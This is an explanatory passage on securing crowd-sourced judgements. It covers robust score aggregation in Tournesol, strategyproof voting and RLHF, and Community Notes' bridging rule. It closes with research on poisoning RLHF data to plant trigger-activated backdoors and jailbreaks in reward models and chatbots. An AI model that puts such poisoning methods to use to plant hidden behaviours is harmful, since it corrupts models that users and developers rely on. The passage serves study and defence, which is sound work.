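Plain averaging makes the gap between items 3 and 4 the largest, when it should be half the size of the gap between items 2 and 3. The order is still correct in this example, but averaging can change that too. If the first group had added 5 to the true scores and the second had subtracted 5, the averages would have been 3, −1, 1 and −3, putting the worst item first and the best last even though everyone agreed about all four.

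### Why separate normalisation fails

One remedy is to put each person's scores on a standard scale before combining them, but this can also distort the gaps. Min-max normalisation, for example, turns a person's lowest score into 0 and their highest into 1. In the last row of the table, this makes the middle gap four times as large as the others instead of twice as large.

Allouah and colleagues prove that a method can't guarantee sparse unanimity if it normalises each person's scores without using anyone else's, then combines the results one item at a time. The result holds under mild conditions, which the mean, the median and the regularised median all meet.

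The proof uses items with true scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each person judges items 1 and 2 and one other item, honestly and without mistakes. Min-max normalisation gives the other item a score of 1, since it is always that person's favourite. With 1,000 items, item 3 would tie with item 1,000. As the number of items grows, the correlation between the results and the true scores falls towards zero.

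The existing data can be used to fix this, because everyone has judged items 1 and 2 and the gap between those two can serve as a common unit. But using it means adjusting one person's scores based on other people's, which gives hostile contributors a new way to attack. Someone who disagrees with you could try to shrink your scale until you seem almost indifferent between a good video and a bad one.

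### How Mehestan works

Allouah and colleagues named their method Mehestan, after one of the earliest proto-parliaments in Asia. It has four steps, shown here on the four-item example with enough people in each group:

1. Normalise each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. The first group's scores become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1.
2. Find a scaling factor for each person. For every pair of items that two people both scored differently, Mehestan divides one person's gap by the other's, then averages these ratios. It combines the results from all comparable people into one factor. Here both groups have a gap of 2/3 between items 2 and 3, so every factor is 1.
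3. Find a shift for each person in a similar way. The second group's scores for items 2 and 3 are 1/3 lower than the first group's. Everyone moves towards the average, so the first group's scores go down by 1/6 and the second group's go up by 1/6.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the regularised median. The groups now agree, and the four items get −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6.

The gaps between these scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, in the same proportions as the true ones. The scaling factors were 1 only because both groups covered equally wide ranges. If the second group had skipped item 4, its gap between items 2 and 3 would have been 1 after normalisation. The factors would then have been 5/4 for the first group and 5/6 for the second, making the gap between items 2 and 3 equal to 5/6 in both groups.

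Steps 2 and 3 need an average that hostile contributors can't control but that equals the ordinary mean once enough people take part. Allouah and colleagues found this the hardest part to design. They use the Lipschitz-robustified mean, which first finds the regularised median of the n inputs, with L/4 in place of L. It then pulls any input more than L × n / 4 from this median in to that distance, and takes the ordinary mean of the resulting values.

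Suppose L is 0.1, 199 people report 1 and one hostile person reports 1,000. The ordinary mean is about 6. The robustified mean has its centre at 1 and a permitted distance of 0.1 × 200 / 4 = 5, so it replaces the 1,000 with 6 and gives 1.025. If the hostile person were the only contributor, the permitted distance would be 0.025 and the result would be 0.05.

One person can change the centre by at most L/4, the permitted distance by at most L/4 and the average of the limited inputs by at most L/2, so they can change the result by at most L in total. With enough honest people, the restriction has no effect. If every input lies between −2 and 2, the robustified mean equals the ordinary mean once there are at least 160 people.

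Mehestan uses L/7 inside each step to keep one contributor's total effect within L. A contributor can change other people's adjusted scores by up to L/7 through the scaling factors and by up to 5L/7 through the shifts. They can also move the final regularised median directly by up to L/7, for a total of L. The first step helps by keeping every score between 0 and 1, so a small error in someone's scaling factor can't cause a huge error in their scores.

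### How many people it takes

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is L-Lipschitz resilient and satisfies sparse unanimity if the number of people who score each item is at least

(8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest non-zero gap)²

In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. With L at 0.1, the formula gives 80 × 16 = 1,280 people per item. The proof appears to use L in one place where the method uses L/7, so the safe figure may be seven times higher. The formula gives a worst-case figure, and working through the example shows that 82 people in each group would be enough.

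For a realistic database, the formula gives impractically large numbers. If two of the items differed by only 0.01, it would require 12.8 million people per item. Tournesol has about 11 comparisons per video. The theorem shows that the method approaches the right answer as participation grows, but it gives little indication of how accurate the method is on a typical video.

Halving L also doubles the number of people the formula requires. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another secure method could avoid this increase.

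Unanimity is also a very strong assumption. The limit on each contributor always holds, but the guarantee of correct scores applies only when everyone has the same preferences and nobody is hostile. A more useful guarantee would recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active contributors. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can do this. If they are right, sites with sparse data will have to choose between limiting each person's influence and guaranteeing that the scores reflect the majority's preferences.

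### Tests on simulated contributors

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated contributors and 300 items. All the honest contributors had the same true preferences but reported them on randomly chosen scales. To make the data unfair as well as sparse, half of them never scored the best 20% of items, and the other half never scored the worst 20%. The researchers compared four methods by how strongly their results correlated with the true scores, and repeated each test 20 times.

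| Method | No hostile contributors | With hostile contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Failed to recover the true scores | Failed |
| Min-max normalisation, then median | Best on the sparsest data, but never fully recovered the scores | Had no limit on each contributor's effect |
| Mehestan, no limit (L infinite) | Recovered the scores once contributors judged enough items | Did poorly |
| Mehestan, L = 0.1 | Slightly worse than with no limit | Did better than with no limit |

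In the test with hostile contributors, each honest person scored about 8% of the items, while the hostile ones scored every item and all submitted the same random scores. If 15 of the 150 contributors were hostile, the average item would have 15 hostile scores and only about 11 honest ones. The test was demanding because a small minority of attackers could outnumber the honest scorers on most items, but it was also easy because random scores are much less dangerous than scores chosen to promote a particular item.

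Mehestan also performed better than the simpler methods when a few items had extreme true scores. Min-max normalisation then squeezes the other items together, because the extreme ones take up most of the range from 0 to 1.

The result on the sparsest data matters most for Tournesol, where the average user's 19 or so comparisons cover at most 38 videos, or 0.1% of the total. This is far sparser than the data in the test with hostile contributors. When people judge very few items, Mehestan has too few pairs of people to compare, and its scaling factors become unreliable.

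### What Tournesol changed

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that Tournesol has used since September 2023. The paper is a retitled revision, from September 2024, of Tournesol's technical paper. Solidago calculates trust scores, voting rights and individual scores, then uses an adapted form of Mehestan to put the individual scores on a common scale and combine them.

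The largest change is that Solidago sets the scale with up to 100 calibration contributors, the people who have compared the most videos among those with a trust score of at least 0.1. It scales them against one another and then fits everyone else to their scale. Mehestan compares every contributor with every other, which would mean about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people, and Tournesol's server has only four processor cores. Under Mehestan, the scale of someone who has judged three videos would also depend heavily on the very few people they can be compared with. Even with Solidago's shortcut, an update takes 40 minutes.

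This is a sensible response to sparse data, but it weakens the security guarantee. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods relying on a chosen set of reference items or people usually aren't Lipschitz resilient, because the results can jump when the set changes. Omar's trust of 0.107 would let him be a calibration contributor if he were active enough, but if Nadia vouched for a second person, his trust would fall below 0.1 and he would lose his place. Everyone's scale could then change a little at once, with no proven limit on the size of the change.

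The August 2023 version of the technical paper, *Tournesol*, openly favours accuracy over security at this step. It gives the calibration contributors a large weight, on the grounds that the site had few active users and that scaling errors did not seem critical. The second reason is plausible for now, since distorting the scale is a clumsy way to promote one video. However, a distorted scale could let an attacker weaken many people's opinions at once.

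Solidago also skips the normalisation from 0 to 1, because scores fitted to comparisons already have a roughly meaningful scale. This removes the ceiling on scores that Mehestan's proof relies on. To compensate, Solidago tightens the limit on each calibration contributor's scaling factor when that person's scores are large. After scaling, many scores were still more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so Solidago divides all scores by a robust measure of spread, chosen so that about 90% fall within a normal range.

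### Uncertainty and the meaning of zero

Some individual scores rest on dozens of comparisons and others on one. Solidago estimates how far each score could move before the contributor's comparisons became about 2.7 times less likely, and calls this distance the uncertainty, Δ. It can differ between the upward and downward directions. When Solidago combines people's scores, it replaces each |z − θ| in the regularised median with

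√(Δ² + (z − θ)²) − Δ

This makes a contributor's pull weaker when z is close to their score. The pull is 0.45 when z is half of Δ away, 0.71 at a distance of Δ, and 0.95 at three times Δ. An unsure contributor therefore pulls strongly only when z is far from their score. The pull never exceeds 1, so the proof of the limit still holds for this step.

The regularised median pulls every score towards zero, so the choice of zero point matters. Contributors mostly choose good videos to compare, but without a correction, an average video on Tournesol would score about zero, the same as a random YouTube video nobody has compared. Solidago therefore shifts the scale so that about 15% of scores fall below zero. In effect, this assumes that about 15% of the videos people compare are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video.

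The shift makes the drawback of security easier to justify, because the score of a video with few judgements now falls back towards that of an unknown video instead of an average good one. But Tournesol chose the 15% figure rather than measuring it. The team picked it partly because it put most individual scores near 50 on a displayed scale from −100 to 100, which left room above for the best videos.

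### Favouring videos that few people dislike

The 2023 version combined people's scores with the regularised median. Solidago instead uses a regularised 20th percentile, the value that 20% of scores fall below. This is meant to favour videos that nearly everyone considers good over those that half the community loves and the other half hates.

In the tug-of-war, people who want a higher score now pull with a quarter of the force of those who want a lower one. No pull exceeds 1, so L still limits each person's effect at this step. The paper's formula gives the weaker pull to those who want a lower score, which is probably a mistake because it would select the 80th percentile.

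The change can reverse the ranking of two videos. Suppose 70 people give a video 3 and 30 people give it −1. Its average is 1.8, but its Solidago score is −1, below that of a video that all 100 people score at 0.5. When Hoang and colleagues varied the percentile on 484 videos that had plenty of comparisons, the videos that fell furthest in the ranking were political or dealt with divisive topics such as eating meat. Whether this is desirable depends on what the recommendations are for. It discourages propaganda, but it also gives a minority of just over 20% something close to a veto over videos that most people value.

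It also worsens the trade-off for security, because more people must agree on a video's score before the combined score matches theirs. With L at 0.1, it takes 80 people who score a video at 2 to bring its combined score to 2, compared with 20 under the regularised median.

### What it takes to get a video recommended

Solidago converts a combined score x into a displayed score with the formula

displayed score = 100 × x / √(1 + x²)

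Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Two contributors can raise x to at most 0.2, which is displayed as 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that a recommendation needs at least three people. They chose L with this in mind. If L were 0.05, only videos with a very large number of contributors could get a noteworthy score, while at 0.2 three people could push a video's displayed score past 40.

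On a video that no trusted person has compared, the 2 units of voting weight that fake accounts share can also raise the displayed score to at most 19.6, just short of a recommendation. But one accomplice with Omar's trust of 0.107 would raise that maximum to 20.7, enough for a recommendation.

These figures assume that upward pulls count in full, as they did under the regularised median. If they count for only a quarter as much, as the 20th percentile requires, a recommendation takes at least nine fully trusted people, and untrusted accounts alone can't get a video above 5.

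However, sabotage becomes easier. Suppose ten fully trusted people all give a video a score of 3. Their reduced upward pulls bring its score to 0.25, which is displayed as 24 and is enough for a recommendation. A hundred fake accounts with a combined weight of 3 can then pull downwards at full strength, lowering the displayed score to about −5. Under the regularised median, the same attack would lower it only from 71 to 57. Uncertainty would change these numbers somewhat, but promoting a video would still be harder than demoting it.

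### How much of the guarantee is left

The limit of 0.1 per unit of voting weight holds for the last step if everyone's scaled scores stay fixed. But a contributor's comparisons can also affect other people's scales, the position of zero, the measure of spread and the choice of calibration contributors. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no end-to-end security guarantee for the system. The guarantee of sparse unanimity doesn't apply either, because most Tournesol contributors have too few videos in common.

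The remaining evidence comes from two simulations. In one, 30 users judged 50 items, and the untrustworthy users scored items opposite to the consensus. With a small L, the results still correlated positively with the true scores when most users were untrustworthy, but a larger L was more accurate when most were honest. In the other, users preferred to judge items they already liked, and a very strict limit on the scaling step made the results worse because it left people's different scales almost uncorrected.

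Both simulations assumed that everyone with a trusted email address was honest, so they didn't test an attacker with a university account. According to their published settings, they used the regularised median rather than the 20th percentile. Outsiders can check this because the software is free and Tournesol's *Algorithms for Secure Algorithmic Governance* (2023) gives the commands for rerunning both experiments with different settings.

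## Strategic answers and organised factions

Real people with one account each can still distort a score by misreporting what they want. Suppose five people's ideal scores for a video are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and each wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own. If all five report honestly, the mean is 4.4. But the last person can raise the mean to 8 by reporting 26 instead of 8.

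Limiting scores to between 0 and 10 doesn't make people report honestly. They stop exaggerating further once the people who want 2, 3 and 4 all report 0 and the other two report 10. The mean is then 4, and nobody can bring it closer to the score they want by changing their report. A mean of 4 is reasonable, but the database contains three zeros and two tens, although four of the five people wanted something between 2 and 5.

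The median of the honest scores is 4, and the person who wants 8 can't raise it. Their score is already above it, so reporting 26 changes nothing, and reporting less than 4 would only lower the result. A rule is strategyproof if no contributor can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median has this property when people vote on a single number and prefer results closer to their ideal. With an even number of voters, picking the point halfway between the two middle scores isn't strategyproof. If two people want 0 and 1, the first can report −1 and get exactly 0. Moulin's solution was to add a fictitious voter.

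Strategyproofness is different from resilience, which limits how far one person can move the result, whether or not they benefit. With only one contributor, the median is strategyproof, because that person gets the score they ask for, but it isn't resilient. Mehestan's robustified mean is resilient but not strategyproof. In the earlier example with 199 reports of 1, a last person who wants 2 gets 1.005 by being honest and 1.025 by reporting 1,000, so lying still brings a small gain despite the limit. The regularised median has both properties for a single score, although Tournesol's version brings back some reward for exaggerating, because unsure contributors pull the result harder when their scores are further from it.

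### Steering a chatbot by misreporting

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies k contributors who each compare n pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. Each response has known features, such as warmth or length, and a contributor's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. Honest contributors choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while strategic ones answer as if they had different weights. Each contributor wants a chatbot that they like, while the developer wants to maximise the contributors' average reward.

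An RLHF method is strategyproof in this setting if a contributor can never get a higher expected reward by answering with false weights instead of true ones, whatever data the others supply.

Suppose nine contributors give warmth a weight of 1, a tenth gives it −1, and all ten give emojis a weight of 0. The chatbot can write a warm response without emojis (warmth 1, emojis 0) or a brisk one with them (warmth −1, emojis 1). The average weight on warmth is 0.8, so the warm response scores 0.8 and the brisk one −0.8. If the tenth contributor instead answers as if they gave emojis a weight of 20, the average weight on emojis rises from 0 to 2. The brisk response then scores 1.2, and the chatbot adopts a style that nine of the ten contributors dislike.

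Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic contributor can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method meant to maximise average reward. Their proof uses a similar exaggeration of an irrelevant feature. They show that MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the least satisfied contributor, isn't strategyproof either. They cite earlier work which found that standard RLHF implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it. Borda voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

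### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method with k contributors achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. With ten contributors, it may achieve only a tenth, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. A method that follows one contributor may give the other nine nothing they want, and one restricted to two responses may have to choose between two that nobody likes. The theorem applies when voters can rank the options in any order. It doesn't cover the median of the video scores, where we assume, for example, that someone whose ideal is 8 prefers 5 to 4.

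Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add an assumption, that the developer can adjust each feature of the chatbot independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

1. Estimate each contributor's weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Find the range of weights that would be plausible given those comparisons.
3. Take the median weight for each feature separately, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
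4. Choose the chatbot that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

In the emoji example, the median weights are 1 for warmth and 0 for emojis no matter what the tenth person reports, so the chatbot stays warm.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can shift the median in ways that reward a lie. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that a contributor can gain is about

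κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and κ is large if the person's comparisons say little about some of the chatbots that the developer could build. Four times as many comparisons per person halve this limit.

When everyone is honest, the loss in average reward is at most about

√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best chatbot. Recruiting more people shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the developer doubles the number of contributors, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, which means eight times as many in total. The median contributor to PRISM made only 19. These are upper limits, so the method may do better in practice, but the evidence for it consists of proofs and not trials with people.

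The assumption about features is also hard to meet, since a more thorough answer is usually longer. The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as more people join. If 60 people give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 give it −5, the average is −1.4, but the median is 1. The method would then make the chatbot warmer, because the median does not reflect how strongly the 40 object.

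### The geometric median

Taking a separate median for each feature can also give a result that makes no sense. Suppose three people vote on how a recommender should divide its suggestions between news, science and music, and each wants 100% for a different topic. The median share for each topic is then 0%.

The geometric median gives each a third. It is the point with the smallest total distance to everybody's votes, and as in the earlier tug-of-war, each voter pulls the result towards their own vote with a force of 1. Exaggerating a vote by moving it directly away from the result therefore changes nothing, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes. A voter can still gain by changing the direction of the pull.

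If contributors disagree strongly about how political a chatbot should be and only slightly about how long its answers should be, their votes lie almost along a line. One contributor can move the result fairly easily along that line, because the people at each end keep pulling in opposite directions. Moving it sideways is harder, because everyone else's pull then tilts back towards the line. Someone who cares about both qualities can therefore get a result they prefer by aiming more of their pull in the political direction than an honest vote would.

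*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2023) proves that there is no fixed limit on how much a voter can gain by lying. In a simple example with three voters, a lie brings the result about 13% closer to the liar's ideal, and in more lopsided cases the gain can be arbitrarily large.

With many voters and smoothly distributed votes, a person who votes honestly gets a result at most 1 + s times as far from their ideal as the best result they could get by lying. Here s measures how unevenly the result responds to pulls in different directions. If the result moves equally easily in every direction, s is 0 and lying gains almost nothing. If it moves four times as easily in one direction as in another, s is at least 0.25, and if it moves 100 times as easily, s is at least 4.

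These figures are less alarming than they sound, because one voter among thousands can barely move the result, and so gains much only if their ideal lies in a very precise position close to it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues are more worried about a vicious circle. Strategic votes flatten the data further, which makes it even more worthwhile to vote along the most polarised direction, until the other qualities hardly count. One remedy is to weaken people's pulls along polarised directions, but finding the right adjustment is still an open problem.

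### Do contributors have the knowledge or the motive?

The person in the emoji example has to know what the others prefer, how the developer combines the data and which responses the chatbot might give. A paid annotator usually knows none of this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that finding the best lie takes information and computation and risks exposure, so a small gain may not justify it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that contributors care about the finished chatbot, but someone paid by the task may care more about finishing quickly. In ordinary paid work, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic answers.

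Crude exaggeration takes much less skill, since anyone can drag a slider to the end. Activists, companies and politicians also have a stronger motive, especially on a public site that publishes its formula and results. Some researchers propose payments that make honesty the most profitable choice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical.

People who share a goal can control the median without lying. If 51 of 100 contributors honestly report the same score, that score is the median, whatever the other 49 report.

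### Approval from both sides

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, is designed to prevent one faction from deciding which notes are displayed. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When the programme began in 2021, it displayed notes that a large enough majority had rated helpful. In February 2022 it switched to bridging-based ranking, which favours items that people with opposing views approve of.

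The core formula predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is a constant for the whole site, i_rater is how generous the rater is, and i_note is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else. The two f terms are viewpoint factors, so their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. The program fits all the values together to past ratings, with penalties on large ones and without labels for who is on the left or right. X displays a note if its i_note is at least about 0.40 and it passes some further checks.

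Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone is equally generous, so i_rater is 0, and μ is 0.2.

| | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Overall approval | f_note | i_note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bridging note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.7 |

A majority vote can't tell these notes apart. The formula in effect draws a straight line through the approval rates of the two sides and reads off the value for an imaginary rater with a viewpoint of 0. This is 50% for the one-sided note and 90% for the other. Subtracting μ gives 0.3 and 0.7, so X would display only the second. (The example ignores the penalties, which would change the numbers slightly.)

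Adding another 900 people at +1 who like the one-sided note would not move the line, so the larger side gains nothing from its numbers here. But the rule doesn't require a majority on both sides. A note would just reach 0.4 if everyone at +1 and 20% of people at −1 approved of it.

The viewpoint factor seems to capture politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and found that the factor matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor of one sign, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had the opposite sign.

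### Accuracy, delay and coordinated raters

The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes, and the result covers only one subject.

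However, many good notes never appear. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it left more than 40% unpublished under every condition they tried, even though all the raters were honest. Sparse data probably explains much of the gap, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

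Notes also appear late. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median delay of about 15 hours from the original post in early 2025. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours, so most reposting is usually over before a note appears.

The formula on its own is also vulnerable to groups that coordinate their ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford and X, calculated in *Gaming Consensus* that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, hostile raters making up 5–20% of the total could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing.

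Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula, and X has other safeguards, including a check for people whose ratings are suspiciously similar. Because of this work, X now also recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. This makes an attack harder, because attackers can no longer rely on rating notes they chose themselves. Employers who assign comparisons to annotators already have some of this protection.

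### Rewarding people for agreeing

Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. Their score rises when a rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. This gives them a reason to predict the outcome instead of saying what they think.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found signs that contributors responded to the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

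But a similar change can look like progress. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared ratings before and after the switch to bridging and found that contributors' viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps. They suggest that the new rule may encourage people to judge notes across party lines. Viewpoint factors can't show which interpretation is right, because someone who has become fairer may submit the same ratings as someone who has learned to guess the outcome. Both studies are also observational, so other changes on the site may have contributed.

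Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by how consistent their ratings are after accounting for their viewpoint, so that a careful dissenter keeps their influence. This method predicted new ratings better than X's did, but a manipulator who rates consistently might also keep their influence.

### Training models to write notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes while people continue to do all the rating. It also suggests training the models on those ratings, which it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The bridging formula would then use those predictions to calculate i_note, which would serve as the reward. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, a draft could earn a high reward by pleasing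 only the larger side.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, or that all have the same inoffensive style. Large numbers of machine-written notes could also exhaust the volunteers who rate them.

X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025, and the number of helpful notes per day has since risen by 86%. The most productive AI writer, built by the Community Notes team, uses a Grok model further trained on Community Notes data. In June 2026, it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that do poorly at first. Miller and colleagues found that people still contributed something different, since 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI-written proposal.

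### True statements that divide people

The formula has no term for a note's accuracy. If everyone on one side accepts an accurate note but only 10% of the other side does, its i_note in the simplified example is 0.35, so X doesn't display it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Community Notes therefore neglects polarising posts by design. They compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same periods.

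| Election | Election notes that reached helpful status | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%. People may write worse notes about elections than about scams, so these gaps don't prove that the rule hid accurate notes. But Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them, so the concern is well founded.

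Defenders reply that a note has to be believed to be useful. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes, and that the features that earn this trust also make it slow and weak on polarising subjects. Bertani and colleagues describe the same trade-off between labelling more posts and having broad support for each label. Independent evaluators rated notes written after the switch as more helpful on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

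The platform also sets the threshold. Lowering it would let through more notes that are accurate but divisive, and more that are merely partisan. Adding AI writers won't necessarily help, because X's own AI writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skips many of the others. If divisive posts seldom get one, it may learn to skip them.

Professional fact-checkers could cover some of what bridging misses, and the two approaches can work together. In the United States, 21% of notes that cited fact-checkers' articles reached helpful status, well above the average. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti see this as a reason to combine fact-checking with bridging. Meta, however, announced in January 2025 that it was ending its American fact-checking programme and introducing community notes.

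## Poisoned judgements in a trained model

Tournesol and Community Notes calculate a separate score for each video or note, so limiting how far one person can move a score also limits the damage that person can do. A reward model instead learns general patterns from comparisons and applies them to responses nobody has judged, so a few false comparisons can have effects far beyond the items they concern. Researchers call it poisoning when someone plants false judgements in training data to change what the trained model does.

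Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 comparisons, and one contributor supplied 50 of them. All 50 prompts contain the same rare word, and each time the contributor picked the more dangerous response. No honest contributor used the word, so nothing in the data contradicts these choices. The reward model may then favour dangerous responses to any prompt containing the word. Someone who is the only person to judge an obscure video also has no one to contradict them, but they can damage only that video's score. A test on 1,000 ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the problem if none of them contained the word. A rule limiting each person to 0.5% of the data would have allowed all 50 comparisons.

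A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the word that sets it off is its trigger. Poisoning can also damage a model's judgement on a whole subject without any trigger. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on about 102,000 comparisons and reversed 0.5% of the labels, choosing those most informative about safety. The model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score for ordinary chat barely moved, from 89.4 to 89.1. Reversing the same number of labels at random did no harm. The researchers chose the labels by examining the reward model's internals, which few real contributors could do.

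The harm can also fall mainly on one group of people. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned example answers, not comparisons. Toxicity rose markedly for prompts in African American Vernacular English but changed little for those in standard American English.

### Who can plant false judgements

| Position | What the attacker controls | What the attacker doesn't control |
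|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The choice between responses, and sometimes the prompt | The wording of the responses |
| Dataset supplier | Prompts, responses and labels | How the developer trains and tests the model |
| Ordinary user | Prompts and button presses | The wording of the responses, and whether the company trains on the feedback |

The supplier has the most freedom to poison a dataset, and a developer who chooses datasets by their effect on a benchmark may not notice. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10% of the comparisons from HH-RLHF favoured responses that criticised AI unprompted whenever the subject came up. Two models trained on the data with DPO learned to do the same, and both still improved on the benchmark.

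### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a paid annotator who writes prompts and labels the responses. Poisoning 212 comparisons (0.5% of the total) was enough to corrupt a reward model. When the attacker's trigger was present, the model scored the safer response higher only 42% of the time, down from 73%. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 74%.

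The chatbot tuned against the reward model was harder to corrupt than the reward model itself. A malicious annotator had to poison about 5% of the judgements to make the chatbot give harmful answers whatever the subject, or 3% for a single subject. The annotator can't write or label the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

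The attack in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had no trigger and was meant only to make answers longer, which costs more where companies charge by the token. Reversing 5% of the labels lengthened the average answer from 63 tokens to 86. The reward model's accuracy at recognising safer responses fell by only one percentage point, to 69%. But the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, so a developer who tested the chatbot as well as the reward model would have been more likely to notice the attack.

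In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3–5% of the comparisons used to train 22 models. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model mention a brand or political topic when a trigger appeared. The average success rate ranged from under 1% to 82%, and larger models were not reliably safer. Behaviour without the trigger usually changed by less than 2%.

Backdoors can also be set off by triggers that were never in the data. When Fu and colleagues used the years 2024 and 2025 as triggers for unhelpful answers, one model's helpfulness score also fell for prompts marked 2026, from 63 to 28. Prompts marked 2021 were unaffected. Searching the data for a known trigger would therefore miss some of the prompts that set off the behaviour.

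Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rises linearly with the share of poisoned data. Under their formula for Llama 3 8B and the brand Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four, from a starting rate of 0.06%. Poisoning 3% of the data raises that rate to about 4.5%, but poisoning 0.1% raises it only to 0.07%. This small increase seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect.

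The most quoted figure from this period is that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough to corrupt a model trained with DPO. It comes from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker first trained a clean copy of the model to find the most influential comparisons. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% selected this way gave a rating of 3.4, the same as poisoning a random 4%. Poisoning a random 0.5% gave only 2.3, about the same as a random 0.1%. The influential comparisons differed between models, so an attacker couldn't easily find them by studying a different model.

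### An ordinary user's thumbs-up

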